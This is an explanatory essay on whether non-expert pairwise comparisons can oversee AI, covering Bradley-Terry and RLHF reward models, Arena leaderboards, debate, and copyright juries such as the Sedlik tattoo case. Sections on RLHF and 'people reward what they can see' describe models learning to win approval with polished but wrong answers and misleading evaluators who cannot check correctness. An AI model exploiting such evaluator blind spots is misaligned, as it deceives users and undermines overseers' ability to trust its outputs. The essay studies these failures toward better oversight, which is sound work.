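# Non-expert side-by-side judgment as a way to oversee AI, and where it fails

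## How side-by-side judgments by non-experts are collected and used

In a side-by-side comparison, someone considers two items together and judges which is better or how alike they are. Courts, AI developers and AI safety researchers rely on such comparisons from lay judges, people without expertise in what they are judging. In music copyright cases, jurors compare two songs. Crowdworkers and ordinary users compare two chatbot answers, and developers use their choices to train and rank models. In experiments on debate, a person hears arguments for two rival answers and picks one. A comparison serves as an oversight signal when developers use it to decide which AI outputs to reward, release or trust.

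Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a jacket cost before a 20% discount brought it down to $80. One answer is just "$100." The other has a heading, three numbered steps and a conclusion in bold: 20% of $80 is $16, so add $16 back, and the jacket cost $96. The short answer is right, since 20% off $96 would leave $76.80. Correctness is the target property, the one this comparison ought to measure. The heading, steps and bold type are surface features, which are immediately noticeable and could be removed from the second answer or added to the first without changing whether either is correct.

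The same problem affects comparisons of whole models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine one model that gives accurate but terse answers and another that gives weaker but longer and attractively formatted ones. A vote between them mixes the difference in substance with the difference in style. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

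### Who compares what

In a US copyright case over a song, jurors listen to both works and decide how similar they are, acting as the "ordinary observer" in the legal tests. The comparison is meant to establish whether the defendant copied expression that copyright protects. Orchestration is a surface feature, since two recordings can have the same instruments and drum sound but unrelated melodies.

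Preference annotation is the collection of people's choices between pairs of AI outputs. Developers hire some of the annotators. For its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on that model's abilities and safety, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the crowd workers the company engages through outside platforms. Other annotators are volunteers. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena's *FAQ* describes a mixed crowd of enthusiasts, students, researchers and everyday users. Some of them will know their subject well, but people often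 ask a chatbot something because they do not know the answer.

In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. The hope, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), is that adversarial argument will bring out information that helps a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct. Experimenters vary the roles. Elasky and colleagues let a critic choose whether to agree with the proposed answer, and they use smaller AI models as judges instead of people. In every version, the judge sees the arguments as well as the answers, and a fluent argument for the wrong answer is a surface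 feature, like bold type.

### A model of the choice

Two people who look at the same pair will often choose differently, so a useful model of comparison has to deal in probabilities. The standard one comes from the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each item a score $s$ and makes the chance of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

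$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the scores differ by 1, and an 88% chance if they differ by 2. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

The model implies exact odds even for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes. It held well for unrelated models and less well for closely related ones. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The explanation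 from choice theory is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, and so tell them apart more sharply. Annotators who produce training data often compare two answers from the same model, which are even more alike. Bakshi and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the same distortion arises there.

For the question of whether to trust lay judges, it helps to split the score difference into a quality difference and a surface difference, each with a weight:

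$$s_A - s_B = w_q\,(q_A - q_B) + w_f\,(f_A - f_B)$$

Here $q$ stands for the target property and $f$ for surface features such as length or polish. Each weight is how much the log-odds of choosing A rise when the corresponding difference increases by one unit. In the jacket question, A is the plain right answer and B is the polished wrong one. Suppose the quality difference is +1 and the surface difference is −1. A judge with $w_q = 2$ and $w_f = 1$ picks the right answer 73% of the time. If the same judge could not work out percentages, so that $w_q$ fell to zero while $w_f$ stayed at 1, they would pick it only 27% of the time. A judge can therefore go wrong without becoming more partial to polish. Some reliance on polish is sensible as long as polished answers tend to be better, but it does harm when the two differences point in opposite directions.

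Li and colleagues applied the same idea to Arena in a method they call style control. Arena's ordinary leaderboard calculation is a logistic regression that predicts votes from which two models were compared. They added terms for differences in answer length and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for the two answers, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) gives about 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

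The fitted weights on style features vary considerably between sets of votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then asked people to compare the results in two rounds of blind voting in October 2026. In the second round, the weight on length was 0.39 per standard deviation, so a one-standard-deviation advantage in length would turn an even contest into roughly 60 to 40. In the first round, it was 0.17, with an interval that included zero, and lists and bold type carried more weight. Part of the first round took place at a language-modelling conference, so many of its voters were presumably researchers, and a preference for length and lists is probably not limited to laypeople.

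Any such fit has two limitations. First, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round, but some of those longer answers were surely better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and note that worked reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Second, votes don't directly measure $q$. The score that remains after style control reflects everything voters liked apart from four countable features, so an air of confidence would still raise it, as would correctness.

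### From choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices to change how a model behaves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to behave in ways the network predicted they would prefer. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method was intended for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. A backflip suits it unusually well because people can see everything they need to judge in the clip.

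OpenAI's InstructGPT work applied the recipe to language, where much less is visible. It had three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and from these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting which answers people would prefer.
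3. The language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores. The team subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

The training objective in step 2 is the Bradley–Terry model again. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the team minimised the average of

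$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and treats the result as a proxy, with no standing as an absolute measurement. The reward is one number, and the objective contains nothing to keep quality and surface apart inside it. If annotators gave weight to formatting, a network that predicts them accurately will give it weight too, and step 3 will pay the language model for formatting.

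The developer also decides what the comparison should measure. The InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes today's preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If the developer wants a pleasant writing style, an annotator who responds to style is doing the job correctly. Lambert compares this training with a newer method that uses verifiable rewards in domains where developers can check answers automatically. Annotators' preferences therefore matter most where no such check exists.

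### From choices to a leaderboard

Arena reveals the models' names only after a vote, and it does not count votes cast with the names showing. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together, because averaging each model's win rate would overrate models that had mostly been compared with weak ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that this method works only if a chain of matchups connects every model to every other. The company has published its code, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* shows how to turn a file of votes into ratings with confidence intervals in a few lines. On the scale that Huang and colleagues use, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them.

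The order of the top models can depend on whether the operator adjusts scores for style, as Arena has done in its default view since May 2025. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' voting, a reference model from NVIDIA scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model scored 1,161. With style control, they scored 1,094 and 1,095. Such rankings also influence development. Arena's *How It Works* says that the company shares some user feedback with developers and tests models before release, so a user's vote may help decide which version of a model the public gets.

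### Random error and shared error

Some mistakes are slips, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, and they vary from voter to voter. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Errors of this kind cancel out as judgments accumulate, so collecting more judgments is enough to overcome them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) puts the number needed at about $2.63/\delta^2$ for a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level, where $\delta$ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. That is about 731 judgments for a model that wins 56% of the time and about 2,900 for one that wins 53%.

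Shared error is a mistake that most judges make in the same direction. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong in this case. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of preferring the $96 answer. A majority of three people then gets the jacket question wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 people gets it wrong about 98% of the time. In terms of the weighted score, the logistic curve already allows for random error, but shared error arises when the surface term outweighs the quality term for most judges.

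The usual quality checks mostly catch careless mistakes. Huang and colleagues planted pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and first-round voters passed 100 of 102. This is good evidence that the voters were reading the answers, but it doesn't show that they could spot a mistake stated confidently. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, but a shared bias toward polished answers would also produce agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independent choices, free of annotator effects, among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and notes that these assumptions are often violated in practice. Even fully independent judges can make the same error, such as taking a numbered list as a sign of care.

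### The oversight problem

A person choosing between two AI answers may be unable to check whether either is correct. They can then judge only by what they can see, and a capable model could learn to produce the features they favor, even in a wrong answer.

Some people trust a non-expert's side-by-side comparison, others think non-experts judge appearance, and a third group would keep the non-expert but provide help, such as an opposing argument. They disagree on four questions: whether jurors compare the works or the way the parties present them; whether non-experts prefer the better AI answer, and whether experts do any better; what happens when developers train a model to win comparisons; and whether hearing both sides makes a judge more accurate.

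## The case for trusting the non-expert's comparison

Asking a non-expert to compare two things is sometimes a better test than asking an expert, because the non-expert's reaction is what the test is meant to measure. US courts have reasoned this way since the nineteenth century, and people who build AI products for the public can make much the same argument.

### When the lay reaction is what matters

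In 1861, the silverware firm Gorham & Co. patented the "cottage pattern," a design for spoon and fork handles that became very popular. A rival named White later patented two designs that looked much like it, and the company that had taken over Gorham's patent sued. One of White's experts counted 15 differences between the cottage pattern and White's 1867 design. The trial court asked how the handles would look to someone in the trade who examined them side by side. It refused to rely on casual shoppers, whose observation it called "casual, heedless, and unintelligent," and it found no infringement.

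The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Gorham Company v. White* (1871). Congress had created design patents to encourage people to make goods look new and attractive, and designers are rewarded through sales, mostly to ordinary buyers. If those buyers mistake White's spoons for Gorham's, Gorham loses the sales that the patent exists to protect, even if a silversmith could easily tell the two apart. An expert can always find some difference, even between a banknote and a good forgery, so no one would ever be liable under a test based on what experts can see. "Experts, therefore, are not the persons to be deceived," the Court wrote. It asked instead whether "an ordinary observer, giving such attention as a purchaser usually gives," would buy one design supposing it to be the other.

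The federal appeals court in New York reasoned similarly about music in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, had accused Cole Porter of copying several songs. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that a jury could hear from experts and analyze the music in detail to decide whether Porter had copied at all. The jury also had to decide whether Porter took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he had wrongfully appropriated something of Arnstein's. The test for that second question was the response of ordinary listeners, and the impressions of experts with "refined ears" were "utterly immaterial." Frank's reason was that the law protects a songwriter's potential income, which depends on the public liking the songs.

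Both courts still gave experts a role, which was to predict how lay people would react. Frank would have let musicians help the jury judge how lay listeners would respond. The Supreme Court relied mainly on witnesses from the silver trade, one of whom estimated that seven out of ten customers would mistake White's design for the cottage pattern.

For much of what people ask of chatbots, such as a bedtime story or a wedding toast, the best answer is largely the one the person asking likes best, and a literary critic's ranking would be irrelevant. Warmth and polish, which are surface features in an answer to a maths question, are part of the quality $q$ of a toast.

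This argument works only if the people judging belong to the intended audience. *Ordinary Observer and Informed User Walk into a Bar* (Ferrill and Cornell, 2017) explains that the ordinary observer in design patent law is whoever normally buys the product, which can be a trucker in a dispute over tires, or an industrial buyer. Copyright courts are less careful about this. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) notes that only the Fourth Circuit still explicitly emphasizes the work's actual audience. Elsewhere, a juror who would never buy either song may stand in for the fans who would. Similarly, a crowdworker who compares two answers to a nurse's question is standing in for the nurse.

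The judges also have to give things the kind of attention that real users do, and a side-by-side comparison can prevent this. One of Gorham's witnesses, the patent expert Henry Renwick, mistook White's spoons for the cottage pattern until he laid the two side by side and compared them closely. In a law student's article on the copyright test, Graham Ballou quotes a later version by Judge Learned Hand, in which the ordinary observer would overlook the differences "unless he set out to detect the disparities." *Gorham* therefore supports trusting lay judgment more clearly than it supports comparing things side by side. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so showing judges a pair may draw their attention to differences that users would not notice.

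In practice, courts don't always leave the question to lay listeners. *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, which examined a random sample of more than 1,000 opinions from 1978 to 2020, found that courts use expert evidence more often on whether the defendant took too much than on whether the defendant copied. That is the reverse of Frank's scheme. This may be because copyright protects only original expression, and an untrained listener may not know whether a likeness lies in a stock phrase that anyone may use. Frank's court heard enough similarity to send Arnstein's case to a jury, but Charles Cronin, in a comment on the case, finds nothing in common between the songs beyond "a similar motive here and there." Ballou would still trust juries with the question, which he considers "inherently subjective," and wants judges to stop taking it away from them.

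### What users want but cannot see

One objection is that chatbot users often want a correct answer but may be unable to tell whether they have one. Someone who chooses the polished $96 answer to the jacket question wants the original price and hasn't learned it. The analogy with the spoons doesn't hold here, because the buyer's mistake in *Gorham* was itself the injury, so a person who could be fooled was the right judge. If a chatbot user is fooled, the comparison has failed to identify the correct answer.

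One way to separate the two kinds of case is to ask whether the judge would choose differently after learning more. Someone who prefers one wedding toast will probably still prefer it after learning more about toasts, but someone who chose $96 in the jacket question will change their answer after checking the arithmetic. If learning more wouldn't change the choice, we can trust it without further argument. If it would, people who trust non-expert judges have to show that those judges can recognize a correct answer.

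Supporters of non-expert comparison can reasonably argue that recognizing a correct answer is often easier than producing one. Taking 20% off a proposed original price of $96 to see whether it gives the sale price requires less skill than working out the original price, and someone comparing two answers has a reason to check. Whether most people would do so is an empirical question.

### Comparing is easier than scoring or producing

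The idea of measuring quality through comparisons is almost a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), showed how to build a numerical scale from nothing but judgments of "better" and "worse." He assumed that the apparent quality of a thing, such as a sample of handwriting, varies a little each time someone looks at it. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical apparent qualities of two samples, then

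$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the sizes of the variations, $r$ is the correlation between them within a single comparison, and $x_{12}$ is the share of judgments that favor the first sample, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. In the simplest version, both variations have size 1 and $r$ is zero, so the distance is $1.41\,x_{12}$. If 76% of judgments favor the first sample, $x_{12}$ is 0.71 and the samples are one unit apart. The Bradley–Terry model also converts shares of judgments into distances, but it uses a logistic curve.

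The correlation $r$ helps explain why a comparison can be steadier than a score. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, so much of the mood's effect cancels out when they are compared. With $r$ at 0.5, the difference varies by 1 unit, instead of 1.41 when $r$ is zero. But Thurstone also described the opposite effect, where a fine sample makes the one beside it look worse and exaggerates the gap. He expected $r$ to be close to zero for complicated things like handwriting, so canceling moods may not help much with essays or chatbot answers. Comparisons still have the advantage there that judges don't need to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means.

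Thurstone's "first requirement" was to specify what the judges are comparing. A judge told only to pick the "better" handwriting may go by legibility or by beauty, and the resulting scale will mix the two.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons in 2017 mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. This was an impression from their own work, not based on measurements of speed or accuracy. In tests with a simulated judge that knew the true score, comparisons trained agents much better than scores did on simulated robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

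"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that on eight robotics tasks, 700 human choices were enough to train agents nearly as well as the true score did. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made the choices for six of the tasks, and one of the researchers made them for the other two. On a task with a four-legged robot, human choices worked better than a simulated judge's, apparently because people had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The method failed on the game Q*bert, where an agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate. The paper's famous backflip is weaker evidence for trusting non-experts, because the researchers made all 900 comparisons themselves.

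Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Labelers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two short summaries, and the team used these choices to train a language model with RLHF. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the model's summaries to those the posters had written themselves. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their success, but a larger version still won about 65% of comparisons after the team adjusted for length.

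The choices also reflected the substance of the summaries. The team made false versions of summaries by swapping people's roles, so that, for instance, the wrong partner had ended the relationship. The larger reward model scored the true version higher 97% of the time. A model that had learned to reward only fluency could not have done this, since the two versions were about equally fluent.

On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. But these labelers were unusually well prepared. In paid training, they learned which summaries the researchers preferred and why, and the team kept only those who worked quickly enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In an earlier project, where labelers had less contact with researchers, they approved of summaries that researchers considered fairly poor.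 The 77% is good evidence that non-experts can learn to apply someone else's standard, but much weaker evidence about how untrained voters would judge.

Summaries also suit the method because the labeler can check them against the original post. Stiennon and colleagues point out that anyone can catch an inaccurate summary of a news article by reading the article. They proposed future work on tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. The early successes in preference learning therefore support trusting lay comparisons when the judges have the information they need to evaluate the output.

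### Independent errors cancel out

Even if individual judges are often wrong, a majority of them may be right. The French mathematician Condorcet made this argument in 1785. Suppose there is an odd number $n$ of judges, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

When each judge has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. This reverses the jacket example, in which each judge had a 60% chance of being wrong. In a group of 101, an average of 60.6 people choose the right answer, and only 51 need to. That number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{101 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}$, or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if the number falls about two standard deviations or more below its average,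 which happens about 2% of the time.

This argument for public leaderboards and large preference datasets is attractive because each voter need only be somewhat more accurate than a coin flip. But that has to hold on the particular question being judged, and an average accuracy of 60% across many questions does not guarantee it. Suppose people have a 70% chance of being right on four-fifths of questions, but only a 20% chance on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer looks more convincing. Their average is still 60%. A majority vote of 101 people will be right on almost all of the easier questions and wrong on almost all of the deceptive ones, so its accuracy will be about 80%, and adding a thousand more judges would not improve it.

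In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers did so 77% of the time. If the labelers had made independent errors and every pair had been equally difficult, the majority would have reached about 81%. The shortfall could come from shared errors, a mixture of easy pairs and near coin-flips, or inconsistency among the researchers, so these figures don't show how much error the labelers had in common. The team usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

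Thurstone saw a danger in pooling judges, but considered it safe if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements." An error shared by all the judges would meet that condition, because it doesn't split the group. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone described the unit of his scale as "frankly subjective" but valued the method's "formal checks of internal consistency," such as whether the distances between items add up. Judges who always favored the longer answer could pass those checks easily, because their choices would produce a consistent scale of length.

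## The case that non-experts judge appearance

Skeptics suspect that lay judges often go by appearance. Even an attentive judge has to do so if the property that matters isn't visible in either item. Jurors comparing two works in a copyright case, for example, can see how similar the works are but not which similarities the law protects.

### The Ninth Circuit's two tests

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires a copyright owner to prove substantial similarity under two tests. Under the extrinsic test, a judge or jury compares only the elements that copyright protects, with help from experts. Under the intrinsic test, jurors decide without experts whether an ordinary, reasonable person would find the works substantially similar in "total concept and feel."

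The lay test began as a way to protect artists. Judge Anthony Johnstone traces its history in a separate opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), starting with a 1970 dispute over greeting cards. Anyone was free to use most of what the rival cards shared, such as common phrases. The court still ruled for the copyright owner, because the combination of words, artwork and layout was original and the cards were the same "in total concept and feel." In 1977 the court built that phrase into a two-part test, in a case where the makers of the children's television show *H.R. Pufnstuf* accused McDonald's of copying its main character to create Mayor McCheese. The extrinsic part compared the works' ideas, and the intrinsic part compared how each work expressed them. Later judges expanded the extrinsic part until it covered expression too. The court kept the intrinsic part,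 though by 1990 it was calling that part "virtually devoid of analysis."

*Our Bizarre System for Proving Copyright Infringement* (2010), an article by the law professor Mark Lemley, argues that courts use experts for the wrong question. Courts that follow *Arnstein v. Porter* let experts help decide whether the defendant copied, but have lay listeners decide whether the defendant took too much. Lemley thinks jurors can often work out for themselves whether someone copied, as they do with other disputed facts. He thinks they need an expert to decide whether the copying was unlawful, because they have to separate what the author created from ideas and stock material.

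The first half of this argument is weaker for music, where it can take a musicologist to tell a copied melody from a common one, but the second half is harder to dispute. Lemley, as quoted by Johnstone, expected unaided juries to err mainly by being too generous to copyright owners and so to be "more likely to find infringement in dubious circumstances." In Johnstone's own case, the jury seems to have erred in the other direction.

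### The traced photograph

In 1989, the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik made a portrait of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis against a black background, with his fingers over his lips as if to say "Shh!" Sedlik arranged the fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted Davis's hair, chose his clothes and set the lighting. In 2017, the celebrity tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, offered a free tattoo of Davis to a friend who played the trumpet. The friend sent Sedlik's photograph to her assistant. Von Drachenberg traced it to make a stencil, applied the stencil to his arm, then did nearly all the shading freehand with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference."

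Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. Von Drachenberg admitted that the main features of the two images were "very similar." She also said she had added shading and texture to the face, altered the hair to suggest movement, and left out the black background and Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm. They found that the tattoo, a preliminary sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar to Sedlik's portrait. Von Drachenberg had conceded substantial similarity for four other posts, which showed the portrait itself, but the jurors found that those were fair use, a defense that permits some copying.

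The trial judge, Dale Fischer, let the verdict stand, and a three-judge appeals panel affirmed it on January 2, 2026. The panel could overturn the jury only if the evidence allowed just one reasonable conclusion, contrary to the jury's. It declined to replace the jurors' impression with its own. Since Sedlik had to win on both tests and had lost on the intrinsic one, the panel never reached the extrinsic test and did not rule on whether Von Drachenberg had copied the features that Sedlik created. The panel upheld the fair use finding separately. According to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict*, the panel reasoned partly that the posts were unlikely to affect the market for the photograph.

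Two of the three judges clearly thought the jury was wrong about the tattoo. At the July 2025 hearing, Judge Kim Wardlaw had said that "it is the same photograph, it's on a different medium," as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ninth Circuit Raises Doubts About Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win* (2025). In a concurring opinion, Wardlaw suggested dropping the intrinsic test. The Copyright Act excludes concepts from protection, yet the test requires jurors to consider a work's "total concept," and its "feel" may come from things that nobody owns. Wardlaw contrasted this with a 1991 Supreme Court case about a copied telephone directory, in which the justices separated the facts, which anyone may copy, from the publisher's selection and arrangement. They did not ask how the two directories seemed to an ordinary reader.

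Wardlaw also doubted that lay people can recognize copying across media. Someone with no training in photography or tattooing may miss similarities that analysis would make obvious, or may find that a photograph and a tattoo almost never feel the same. Wardlaw warned that the test leaves artists exposed to "clever thieves," a phrase from the treatise *Nimmer on Copyright*.

Johnstone noted that Sedlik had shaped Davis's pose, expression and hair, as well as the light and the camera angle, and that all of these reappear in the tattoo. He thought the jurors had let trivial differences distract them, and wrote that "a jury's job is to find facts, not feelings." He also objected that appeals judges can correct jurors' mistakes in only one direction. If jurors find infringement because two works share unprotected material, judges can use the extrinsic test to overturn the verdict. But the court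 has never overturned a verdict of no infringement under the intrinsic test.

The panel's ruling stood for five months, until Chief Judge Murguia's June 2026 order in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* vacated it. A majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case en banc, meaning before a larger group of judges. Sedlik's lawyers say in Glaser Weil's *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case* that this is the first copyright case the court has agreed to rehear en banc in seven years. At the argument on September 29, 2026, Sedlik's side urged the judges to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* lists the case as argued and submitted, with no decision yet.

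### What can be said for the jury

The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether trivial differences distracted them. Fischer inferred, as the rules for reviewing a verdict required, that they had found that the works shared only unprotected elements. That is at least possible, because copyright doesn't protect Miles Davis's face, and Wardlaw accepts that it doesn't protect a pose by itself. The jurors may also have disliked calling a gift to a friend an infringement, though that is speculation.

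The appeals judges may also have been looking at something different. The jurors saw the tattoo on a living arm, whereas the panel's opinion includes a photograph of it next to Sedlik's portrait. Two flat photographs probably look more alike than a print and an arm do. Wardlaw's remark that it is "the same photograph" is itself an impression of total concept and feel. Johnstone's list of copied features is better evidence against the verdict, because a reader can check each item.

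Von Drachenberg's lawyer, Allen Grodsky, relied on precedent, telling the panel that the court had said "over and over" not to second-guess juries on the intrinsic test, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit weighs tattoo copyright dispute between Kat Von D and photographer*. That argument is about who should decide and doesn't show that juries decide well. Mark Lezama, an intellectual property lawyer, offers a stronger defense in Bloomberg Law's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* (2026), which is that anyone who takes a work apart can lose sight of the combination, and the combination may be the original part. The greeting cards are an example, since an expert who crossed out every stock phrase might have found very little left to protect.

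Eric Goldman, a law professor who calls the intrinsic test a "dumpster fire," told Bloomberg Law that replacing it would probably make more copyright owners lose. Under the current test, jurors can give owners credit for concepts that the law doesn't cover. Some critics of the test supported the verdict. Both concurring judges cite an article by Christopher Sprigman and Samantha Hedrick that criticizes the test, but Sprigman asked the court to affirm in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Christopher Sprigman and Molly Van Houweling* (2025).

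Courts in many other parts of the country filter out unprotected material before comparing the works, as Morgan Lewis explains in *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026). Lezama suggests that the Ninth Circuit could adopt such a test. This would address much of Lemley's complaint, because someone with the relevant knowledge would decide which similarities count. But somebody would still have to rely on impressions to decide whether the remaining similarities are "substantial." Goldman doubts that any wording could settle the borderline cases.

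### People reward what they can see

Skeptics make a similar argument about AI. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separated problems that developers could address by doing RLHF better from problems that call for another approach. Two of the problems in the second group were that people can't evaluate difficult tasks well and that models can mislead them. A model trained on approval is rewarded for answers that people like, so it can gain from any gap between what people like and what is good. The paper was a survey, and it showed more firmly that such a gap is possible than how large it is.

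Surge AI applies the same criticism to leaderboards in *LMArena Is a Cancer on AI* (2026). It compares Arena to a medical system that ranks doctors by the votes of average internet users. Surge argues that visitors skim two answers without checking the facts and vote for whichever looks more impressive, which favors length and heavy formatting. The company sells data labeling by human annotators, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers that volunteers' votes are worthless.

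Without prior knowledge, jurors in the tattoo case can't tell which features of a picture the law protects, just as users often can't tell whether an AI's answer is correct. Anyone trying to win over jurors or users who lack that knowledge can work on the features they will notice. The clever thief in *Nimmer*, for example, alters unessential details to disguise a copy. A language model can do something similar without intending to, because training on annotators' choices rewards whatever they favor.

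But developers can give annotators the help that the *Sedlik* jurors lacked. The labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts had training and could check the original post, so skeptics can accept that they judged well. Skeptics predict that non-experts will judge appearance on harder tasks, where reading the source would take hours or require a degree.

### When the majority is reliably wrong

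Suppose the people judging the jacket question have some sense of which answer is correct, but respond twice as strongly to polish. In the weighted score introduced earlier, this means setting $w_q = 0.5$ and $w_f = 1.0$. Let A be the plain correct answer, "$100," and B the polished wrong one, "$96." A is one unit better in correctness and one unit worse in polish, so

$$s_A - s_B = 0.5 \times 1 + 1.0 \times (-1) = -0.5$$

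$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.5}} \approx 0.38$$

One judge picks the correct answer 38% of the time. If 101 such judges vote independently, the majority picks the wrong answer about 99% of the time, by Condorcet's formula.

The outcome changes completely if the correct answer has a different level of polish, even though the judges and their weights stay the same:

| Polish of the correct answer, compared with the wrong one | One judge picks the correct answer | A majority of 101 picks the correct answer |
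|---|---|---|
| One unit less | 38% | about 1% |
| Equal | 62% | about 99% |
| One unit more | 82% | nearly 100% |

When two answers are equally polished, the majority vote of a large crowd can be very accurate even if each judge has only a slight sense of correctness. This is a reason to match answers for style before showing them to judges, or to correct for style afterwards as Arena does. Both methods cover only the surface features that someone has thought to include. Neither helps if the judges can't detect correctness at all ($w_q = 0$), because they then choose at random between equally polished answers, and adding more judges doesn't make the vote more accurate.

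High accuracy on a test set can also be misleading. Suppose the correct answer is the more polished one in 80% of the test pairs. A single judge is right 73% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 judges is right about 80% of the time. If new models then polish their wrong answers too, so that the correct answer is the more polished one in only half the pairs, the same judge is right 60% of the time and the same majority about 50%. A developer who had measured accuracy only on the first set would have no warning of this drop, because the judges have not changed.

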